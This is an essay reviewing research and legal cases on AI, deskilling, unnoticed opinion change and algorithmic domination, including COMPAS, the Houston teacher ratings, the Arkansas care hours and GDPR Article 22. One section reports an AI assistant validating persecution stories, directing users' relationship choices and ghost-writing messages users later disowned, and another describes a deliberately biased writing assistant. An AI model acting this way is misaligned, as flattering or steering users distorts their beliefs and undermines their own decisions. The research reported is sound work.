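Sánchez suggests that the form of the output matters. When a program draws a box around a possible tumour, a doctor can check it by looking inside the box. But to check a diagnosis written in fluent prose, she has to do much the same reasoning as if she were making the diagnosis herself. This is still a hypothesis, as Sánchez says, but it fits the case of the sailor, who could easily check her receiver against the buoys.

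### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because the program ran only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and in the three months afterwards.

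The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the program, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

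But the doctors may have been busier as well as less vigilant. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the program arrived (Science Media Centre, 2025). The later figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the real increase was probably larger. Doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate as before. And the centres were not randomly assigned to adopt the program, so other changes over those months could explain the result.

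If the fall is real, it also affects how to read trials of such programs. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the detection rate was about 8 percentage points higher with AI than without it. Suppose the doctors in such a trial worked both with and without AI, and using the program had lowered their unaided rate by 6 points. The gain over their original unaided rate would then be only about 2 points.

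A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
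|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The rise was statistically significant only among inexperienced doctors while they were using the program. Experienced doctors got no measurable help from it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to it, and report that some doctors disliked its sound signal.

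The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excluded small polyps, which a less attentive doctor might miss first. Several of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations after they stopped using the program, one of them just 14, so the trial could have failed to detect a modest change. Sánchez seems right to call the Polish result an early signal.

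Relying on algorithms may do more harm to skills that people are still learning than to skills they already have. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than those with only books and notes, and students with the hint version did 127 percent better. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes, but did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the hint version did about as well as the students with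 only books and notes.

Other tutoring programs have improved learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, but they were tested straight after the lessons, so the study didn't measure how much they retained. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues concluded that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. Learning seems to depend more on whether the learner still has to do the part she is meant to learn than on whether she uses AI.

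### Which skills people can afford to lose

A person can lose a skill without becoming less autonomous. Few adults can do long division as quickly as their grandparents could, but hardly anyone thinks calculators control their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a similar example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver. They do not count this as disempowering, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values.

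A useful test of whether losing a skill diminishes someone's autonomy is whether they need it to choose what to do, to check the procedure or to stop using it. A doctor who can no longer add up the points in a risk formula has lost almost no autonomy. But if she can't recognise that an aneurysm has grown quickly, she can't tell when the surgery calculator has left this out. And if she has forgotten how to assess patients without the calculator, she can't stop using it, even if the hospital lets her.

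Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design* that the comparison with calculators is limited, because calculators are far more reliable than most AI systems and their serious failures are easier to notice. For example, a shopper whose calculator shows £900 for two loaves of bread knows she pressed the wrong key. Even so, children learn arithmetic by hand before they use calculators, because it gives them a sense of number that they need later.

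In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when finding their own way. Among the 13 drivers they retested three years later, those who had used it more showed a steeper decline. The samples are small. Even if the effect is real, a driver who has lost her sense of direction can buy a map or ask a stranger when her phone dies, so her loss is mostly an inconvenience, though it would matter more if she lived somewhere with nobody to ask.

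Polyp detection differs from long division in this respect, because programs miss some growths and the Polish doctors had to work without AI on many days. But the patient depends most on the doctor's skill and cannot check the doctor's work. A group can also keep a skill after most of its members have lost it, as long as the rest can find the errors those members would miss.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes: whether a person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. This makes disempowerment easier to measure, but it seems to leave out part of the loss. If a sailor has forgotten how to read a chart but her GPS receiver never fails, her beliefs and actions may be the same as if she had remembered. But she is less able to stop using the receiver, which could matter if its maker tripled the price.

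### Missing warnings and unnoticed opinions

Buijsman and colleagues focus on the people who use decision-support programs, not those whose cases the programs decide. They discuss what they call domain-specific autonomy, or self-government within a particular area of skill. They accept that losing some of it can be worthwhile, as when a programmer writes less code herself but produces better software with AI.

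Their first complaint is that AI systems usually give no sign that they are failing. A shovel with a cracked handle, by contrast, looks and feels wrong. Radiologists learn to notice when a patient has breathed during a scan, and they pause the scan because the image would be unreliable. Even an AI system's stated confidence can mislead, since small changes to an input can make some systems give absurd answers with high confidence.

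Buijsman and colleagues argue that relying on a program that doesn't warn of its errors damages metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. A skilled person works quickly until she feels doubt, then slows down. If nothing prompts the doubt, she can't tell when to question the program. But it seems too strong to say that a user's autonomy is compromised whenever the program itself gives no warning. Even if a sailor's GPS receiver doesn't warn her that a nearby cliff has made it inaccurate, her depth sounder might. A doctor with time to order other tests has some of the same protection.

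Their second complaint is that AI can change people's opinions without their noticing. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. These people were more likely to write posts that matched the assistant's bias and to express the same opinion in a later survey. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, compared with 30 percent when it contradicted their views. In another experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people who had classified medical images with a biased program kept making the same sort of mistake after they stopped using it.

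According to Buijsman and colleagues, a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They think many small, unnoticed changes could add up to a set of values she would reject. This would be harder to repair than a lost skill, since she would use the altered values to decide whether anything was wrong.

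The argument is plausible, but these experiments support only part of it. One changed people's opinions about social media, which are not core commitments, and the other gave people a tendency to misclassify images, which is not a value at all. Neither experiment followed people for long. The proposed condition also concerns whether writers could have noticed the bias, and most writers' failure to notice it doesn't show that they couldn't have. People absorb opinions from newspapers and friends in the same way. Christman's test seems more useful here because it depends on whether a writer would feel alienated from her opinion if she learned how she had come to hold it. Some writers probably would if they learned that researchers had set the assistant to persuade them.

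### Scripts for private life

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four authors. They used software to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values. The software summarised and rated the conversations without revealing them to the researchers.

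Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some cases Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, or called someone's partner "toxic" and told the user what to do. In others it wrote a user's romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

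These last cases are probably the clearest examples of inauthentic decisions in the study, because the users themselves disowned what they had done. Most of the other figures measure only a potential for harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what someone did next or what she values. The study also had no comparison group, and a person who asks Claude to write every message might otherwise have asked her sister or not written at all.

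Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, much as people in the experiments on moral advice preferred flattering models. Such conversations also became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but say the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. They add that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, which by their definition wouldn't always be disempowering.

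### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI can affect people's autonomy through their skills, beliefs and decisions, but that the effects vary with the person, the task and how the person uses the AI. They say that evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools has accumulated, whereas research on critical thinking is still "nascent". Evidence about AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional company, is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that chatbots relieve it or make no difference.

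Their two main examples of declining skill are fairly weak. One is the Polish study, whose fall of 6 percentage points they report as 6 percent. Their survey appeared in February 2026, before the Norwegian trial. The other is a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This could be because AI weakens critical thinking or because people who dislike thinking hard are keener to use AI.

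Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting and little access to records of how people use these systems, and that few have followed users for long. This makes it hard to tell a short period of adjustment from a lasting change. They call the idea that many small losses of autonomy could add up to damage across a whole society "highly speculative".

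### Do safeguards work?

Buijsman and colleagues propose adding warnings to AI systems, which currently lack them. A second program could alert a doctor when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, which is when a model is most likely to fail. A warning could also point out a fact that the model ignores. For example, NarxCare, which estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would show the doctor the mistake. Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. They doubt the value of current explanation tools, because tests have found that users given explanations are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones than users without them.

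Training people to be careful hasn't clearly worked either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases still reasoned worse than those whose advice had no such errors. But every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

Changing the person's role has better support. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people are bad at supervising a system that does their job for them, since errors are rare and attention wanders. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual two radiologists and took less work. The radiologist did not see the AI's opinion while reading, so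 it could not bias her, and she kept practising the whole task. It is reasonable to expect her skills to last, although the study did not measure that.

They also recommend friction, meaning small obstacles that make people reflect before they accept an output. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking reduced people's tendency to cling to the first suggestion they saw. The Turkish tutor is also encouraging, because it withheld the answer and avoided the harm the ordinary chatbot caused. But a student has a reason to put up with friction, since she is there to learn, while a doctor with four minutes per patient may click through without reflecting.

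The last proposal is regular practice without AI, like pilots' refresher training. The Polish centres already switched the program off on some days, and nearly half of the colonoscopies that the researchers counted after its introduction were unaided. The doctors' detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the program caused the fall, practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Practice might help more if the doctors also found out afterwards what they had missed, for instance by having the program review a recording of each unaided examination.

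## When does an algorithm place people under someone else's power?

Friction, warnings and regular practice may protect the people who use a program, but they do little for a patient when her insurer is the one relying on it. The insurer may refuse to pay for her operation because the surgery calculator estimates her risk at below 5 percent.

### Freedom as non-domination

In the best-known account of what is wrong with being in someone else's power, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone dominates us if they could interfere in our lives whenever they chose, even if they never do. He rejects the common view that freedom is the absence of interference, because it implies that a slave is free if his master lets him work, travel and marry as he likes, even though the master could change his mind tomorrow. *Just Freedom* (2014) discusses Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose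 husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she wants. The law of the time would also have let him forbid almost anything, so on Pettit's view he dominates her.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly stay kind takes away very little of it. But this seems to overlook that Torvald may be unlikely to interfere partly because Nora takes care to please him.

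Governments tax and police everyone, but Pettit thinks people can be free under a government they jointly control. Rubel, Castro and Pham explain his standard in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*. All citizens should have equal access to a system of influence over the government, and that system should push the government in a direction they all welcome. When a decision goes against someone, she should then be able to regard it as "just tough luck". A woman whose house stands in the way of a new railway could see it that way if the planners followed a public procedure in which she had as much say as anyone, but not if they always sent railways through districts that voted for the opposition.

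By this standard, an insurer that can set its threshold without checks dominates the people it approves as well as those it refuses. The patient's neighbour, whose estimate is 6 percent, gets her operation, but the insurer could raise the threshold to 10 percent next year and refuse her. It therefore has the same power over both women.

### Who holds the power when a score decides

An algorithm places people under someone else's power when someone attaches consequences to its result, and this can happen with good science as well as with an opaque program. Relativity limits what people can do, since nobody can travel faster than light, but it doesn't put anyone under another person's control. A sailor who thinks it is nonsense can say so and sail on, because nobody enforces it against her. A harbour master who turned away every boat without an approved satellite receiver would have power over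 her, however accurate the receiver was. An insurer could likewise refuse patients on the basis of a simple blood test that every doctor understands.

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) gives a rough test for who has power. One party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect her, could act otherwise, and is not under someone else's effective control. If the calculator is a points formula, the test gives these results.

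| | Can substantially affect the patient | Could act otherwise | Free of others' effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Only because the insurer acts on it | No | No |
| Its maker | Yes, by changing the points | Yes | Partly, since the insurer can cancel the contract |
| The insurer | Yes | Yes | Depends on regulators, courts and competitors |

The insurer has the most direct power over her, but the maker's power may extend to more people. Lazar measures power by its degree (how strongly it affects someone), its scope (how much of their life it covers) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). His example of concentration is Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The head of Northpointe can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another.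 In the past, this required going through legislatures or courts.

Lazar thinks a program could also hold power itself, if it learned its own rules and worked too fast for anyone to control. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. Lazar (2024) is more cautious in a note to *Governing the Algorithmic City*, where he writes that relations between people and bots so far reduce to relations between people, though generative AI may change that. The cautious view fits the surgery calculator better, because the insurer could stop using it at any time. The insurer would benefit from saying that "the computer refused", because that would suggest nobody had made a choice.

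### Could the people affected endorse it?

Knowing who holds power over someone doesn't settle whether they are treating her properly. In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) propose the Reasonable Endorsement Test, which says that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. They base the test on ideas from Kant, John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon about treating people as having purposes of their own.

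The word "reasonably" is important. A teacher who never prepares her lessons may hate the principle that schools should dismiss ineffective teachers, but she can't reasonably reject it, because it is a fair term of cooperation with pupils and colleagues. She could reasonably reject a principle that let schools dismiss teachers by lottery. For algorithms, Rubel and colleagues think the answer depends on four factors:

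- Reliability: whether the system is consistently accurate, though it need not be infallible.
- Responsibility: whether it judges people on things for which they are, and should be, responsible. A teacher should not lose marks because her classroom has no air conditioning, even if she could have repaired it herself.
- Stakes: how much people stand to lose. Teachers might accept an unreliable score that only they can see, but not one that can end their careers.
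- Relative burden: whether the system is harder on some people for arbitrary or unjustifiable reasons, or adds to a disadvantage they already have.

Passing on all four is necessary but not sufficient, because a system can also wrong people by keeping them in the dark.

### The Houston teachers

In 2012, the Houston school district began rating teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary model from the software company SAS that tries to isolate each teacher's contribution to her pupils' test scores. Rubel, Castro and Pham report in *Algorithms and Autonomy* that the district aimed to remove 85 percent of the teachers the model rated ineffective. It removed 20 to 25 percent of them in the first three years, and a federal court found that the scores were its only basis for doing so.

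The teachers had no way to check the calculations. The district also refused to correct clerical mistakes in a score, because correcting them meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score. A typing error about one teacher's classroom could therefore affect another teacher's rating, and neither teacher could find out.

In 2017, the court rejected the argument that using the model was irrational, since American constitutional law requires only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. But it sided with the teachers on procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

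Rubel and colleagues conclude that the teachers could not reasonably endorse the system. The scores were fragile, could depend on other people's typing errors, and could lead to a teacher losing her job. The system may also have burdened some teachers more than others. Journalists who analysed its use in Ohio found that two thirds of low-poverty school districts had positive scores, while two thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones. These figures don't prove that the model was biased, since poor districts might find it harder to attract good teachers. But a teacher in a poor district could not tell which explanation applied to her.

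The test is stricter than American constitutional law. Tennessee used a similar model, which did not cover physical education or art, so schools rated teachers of those subjects partly on their school's average results. When the averages at two schools fell from the best possible score to the worst, a physical education teacher lost her bonus and an art teacher lost her chance of tenure, although observers still rated their lessons excellent. A court upheld the arrangement, but Rubel and colleagues think it wronged both women. That seems right, because neither had taught the subjects on which the state was judging her.

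If SAS had fixed every error, the Houston teachers would have had much less reason to complain about reliability, but the district could still have dismissed them on figures they couldn't challenge. The settlement mainly addressed this second problem. It stopped the district from dismissing teachers on scores they couldn't check, but it didn't make the model more accurate.

### Eric Loomis and COMPAS

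In February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun from a stolen car at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He and Eric Loomis later crashed the car and ran. Loomis said he had got in only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges under an agreement that let the judge consider the more serious ones.

Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores. He scored as high risk for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing violence. Rubel and colleagues note that the report contained a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge referred to them when he sent Loomis to prison.

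Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe kept its method secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the information about himself that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the scores. But it ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports must carry warnings about the program's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

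So Loomis may have lost nothing because of the program, but Rubel and colleagues argue that using it still wronged him. COMPAS is moderately reliable, with an accuracy of about 68 percent according to researchers associated with Northpointe. Its questionnaire asks whether a person's parents separated and whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested, neither of which he is responsible for. The stakes for Loomis were also very high. Defendants could more easily endorse a probation service using the same scores to decide who should get drug treatment.

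The argument about responsibility is hard to apply consistently. Loomis also complained that COMPAS took his gender into account, and Rubel and colleagues agree with the court that this was acceptable, because a program that ignored gender could overestimate women's risk. But Loomis is no more responsible for being a man than for his parents' divorce, so if accuracy can justify counting his gender, it might also justify counting the divorce. They could answer that counting gender prevents an error about a whole group, but the same may be true of family history. A more convincing objection is that the scores predict what someone will do, while a sentence is supposed to be based on what he did. This would exclude both gender and family history from sentencing but allow them in decisions about treatment.

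Relative burden, meaning whether a program burdens one group more than another, raises a different difficulty. Loomis is white, so he had no complaint of his own about the program's higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants, but Rubel and colleagues say the system fails if any defendants could not reasonably endorse it. To test whether relative burden matters, they imagine two programs in a justice system with sensible penalties. The first is used where police search Black citizens more often, and it wrongly labels 40 of 300 Black defendants (about 13 percent) and 10 of 150 white defendants (about 7 percent) as high risk. The second is used where police don't discriminate, and it wrongly labels 13 percent of both groups. The second program is worse for white defendants and no better for Black ones, yet they find only the first clearly objectionable. This is hard to accept as a judgment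 of the programs alone, because replacing the first with the second would help nobody. The objection seems to be mainly to the police searches, which a different program would not stop.

### Tammy Dobbs's care hours

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lives in Arkansas and needs help with most daily tasks. The state used to pay for 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016, a nurse entered Dobbs's answers to a questionnaire into a new program, and her allowance fell to 32 hours, though her condition had not improved. In 2018, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the program had mishandled cerebral palsy, which also lowered many other people's hours. A state judge blocked the program that year because officials had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

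Responsibility matters less here than in Houston, since people don't earn or lose care through their conduct. But Dobbs could hardly endorse an unreliable program that determined whether someone would be there to help her out of bed. She also had no other state agency that could offer her more hours, whereas a teacher might find a job in another district.

### What would justify automated power

Lazar argues that even if a better program had given Dobbs the right number of hours, this would not fully justify the state's power over her. Power over others threatens individual freedom, people's standing as equals, and their collective self-determination, meaning their ability to shape the terms of their life together. Good results may outweigh these objections but don't remove them. To remove them, he says, people must use power for the right ends, in the right way, and with the proper authority.

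In Arkansas, dividing a limited budget fairly would be a justified end. Pursuing it the right way would include treating like cases alike, giving Dobbs a decision she could understand and contest, and removing officials who kept misusing the program. Someone with the proper authority also had to decide how much help a person with cerebral palsy needs. If a software designer in effect made that decision while writing the formula, the wrong person made it, even if 32 hours was a sensible number.

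Lazar illustrates the question of authority with the smartphone apps that traced contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. To work well, the apps had to use a system built by Google and Apple. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing by health officials. Lazar thinks that decision belonged to democratic public health authorities, even if the companies struck the right balance.

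Raz's test of legitimate authority is mainly whether people do better by following someone's directives, so a very accurate program could help its owner pass. Lazar's standards are harder to meet, but in *Governing the Algorithmic City* he says that algorithmic power can be exercised properly and that society should not simply eliminate it.

The last standard is harder to apply to private companies. An insurer could say that its authority comes from the contract the patient signed. That would be a fair answer if the contract stated the threshold and she could have bought a policy without one, but a poor one if every insurer she can afford has the same rule or hers added it after she fell ill.

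### Tasioulas on being judged by a machine

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas asks what people would lose if programs replaced judges altogether. He deliberately focuses on the rule of law, where programs look strongest. He understands it as a set of formal requirements, which he takes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. For example, laws should be general, public, clear and fairly stable, and should demand only what people can do. Officials should also follow the laws they announce. Programs don't get tired, take bribes or forget the rules, so one might expect them to meet this last requirement better than people do.

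The law professor Eugene Volokh goes further, arguing that a program would be fit to replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of legal experts as well as human opinions did. Tasioulas objects that it matters how a decision comes to agree with the law. Like the skin-cancer programs that relied on rulers, one image program told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the photograph. A program might similarly predict court rulings from the names of the judges and law firms. Another program could then write a persuasive opinion for each result, but the law would have played no part in producing the result.

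Tasioulas thinks something would still be missing even with a good explanation. A human judge commits herself to a decision and answers for it to the person it affects. The designers of a program answer for the system as a whole, but none of them has decided this case. Tasioulas mentions offenders who told a psychologist that they would prefer a human judge even if she made more mistakes, and he thinks this is more than nostalgia. He also values the reciprocity of a trial. The defendant can guide his conduct by the law and argue that he obeyed it, and the judge has to consider his argument under the same law.

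Tasioulas doesn't claim that these values always outweigh accuracy or speed. They seem to matter most in a criminal court, where the state condemns someone in public, and fairly little when a council issues parking permits. The cases of the Houston teachers and Tammy Dobbs fall in between. A dismissed teacher might accept a computer's rating more readily if a head teacher had looked at it, agreed with it and was willing to tell her why.

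### Rules against officials

The strongest reply is that many human officials don't live up to this picture. As Tasioulas reports, a study of American asylum cases found that one judge granted 5 percent of applications and another 88 percent, although the cases were assigned at random. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony call such unwanted variation "noise", and Sunstein points out that an algorithm gives the same answer in identical cases. Applicants also can't see into a judge's mind any more than into a learned model, and the reasons a judge writes down may not be the ones that moved her.

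The argument can also be supported from within Pettit's own tradition, whose writers have long preferred the rule of laws to the rule of men. A published points formula would stop a nurse from cutting someone's care because she found him rude. Arkansas officials defended their program partly by arguing that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs. A fixed rule may reduce domination if a person would otherwise depend on an official's mood.

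Tasioulas answers that human judgement at least makes explanation, answerability and reciprocity possible, and that people can reasonably hope for them. That hope does little to help someone assigned to the first asylum judge. His own account of the rule of law offers a better answer. A rule restrains officials only if people can read it, find out whether the officials followed it, and rely on it to stay the same for a while. A points formula printed in a regulation can meet these conditions, but the Houston model could not, because the teachers never saw the rule. A learned model that its maker retrains every month would also meet them poorly, even if the maker published all of its weights.

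A formula also moves discretion to whoever writes it. If the insurer can change its threshold in private, the formula constrains its clerks but not the insurer itself.

Consistency can also make mistakes harder to escape. Suppose three insurers each wrongly refuse 10 percent of patients who need an operation, and a patient could switch between them. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly refuse 1 in 1,000 of these patients, compared with 100 in 1,000 if they used the same program. A way to challenge a program's decisions therefore matters more as more organisations share it. This doesn't justify leaving asylum decisions to chance, since a refused applicant usually can't try another judge.

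### What European law protects

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some of these protections. Under Article 22, organisations may not make a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, she can still give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

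In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that rated people's likelihood of repaying, after which a bank decided whether to lend. The agency could previously say that it decided nothing, while the bank might not know how the agency had reached the score. The court reasoned that, without this ruling, people would face a gap in their legal protection.

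In February 2025, the court ruled on what explanation people are owed for automated decisions, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

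Under such a rule, the patient might learn that the calculator would have put her above 5 percent if her aneurysm had been two millimetres wider. She could then have it measured again. But she would not learn why the insurer chose 5 percent, which is the decision she most wants to dispute.

These protections may change. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that proposals to simplify the EU's AI Act appeared on 19 November 2025 together with a second package on data and cybersecurity. The second package would amend Article 22. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains the worry about contracts. If "necessary" depends on how a company designs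 its service, a lender that employs no loan officers could say automated refusals are necessary because its business depends on them.

An early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. That is only weak evidence about the final law, because the draft also dropped a narrower definition of personal data, and The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that member states have since proposed one. The Council, which represents the member states, approved its text on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so Article 22 still applied unchanged in late October.

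The AI Act adds duties such as human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many programs used in employment, education and other areas. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, and InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

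Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token approval does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human who nearly always follows a score.

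Outsiders still can't easily tell whether a review is real. If an employee upholds 998 of 1,000 refusals, she may be approving them without checking, or the program may be right nearly every time. A regulator could find out by slipping 20 plainly wrong refusals into her pile. If she caught only two, her approval of the others would be very weak evidence that they were correct. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many reviewers would do badly on such a test.

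A nominal reviewer therefore does not resolve the concern about domination, and even a conscientious one may not. The judge in Loomis's case had full authority to disregard his scores, but Loomis still could not examine how Northpointe had calculated them. If the insurer's reviewer can check only whether the estimate is below 5 percent, she cannot help a patient who has a new scan or a good objection to the threshold. Giving her complete discretion would bring back the problem of the two asylum judges.

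It would help more if the reviewer could consider facts the program did not have, had to give reasons, and recorded her decisions so that others could compare them with her colleagues'. She would still work for the insurer, so the patient would also need an appeal to someone the insurer does not pay or control, with the power to reverse the refusal and question the threshold. The appeal would have to be fast. The Houston teachers got their settlement in 2017, five years after Houston began using its model in 2012, and a patient with a growing aneurysm may not have that long. In urgent cases, the insurer might have to pay for the operation first and argue about the threshold afterwards.
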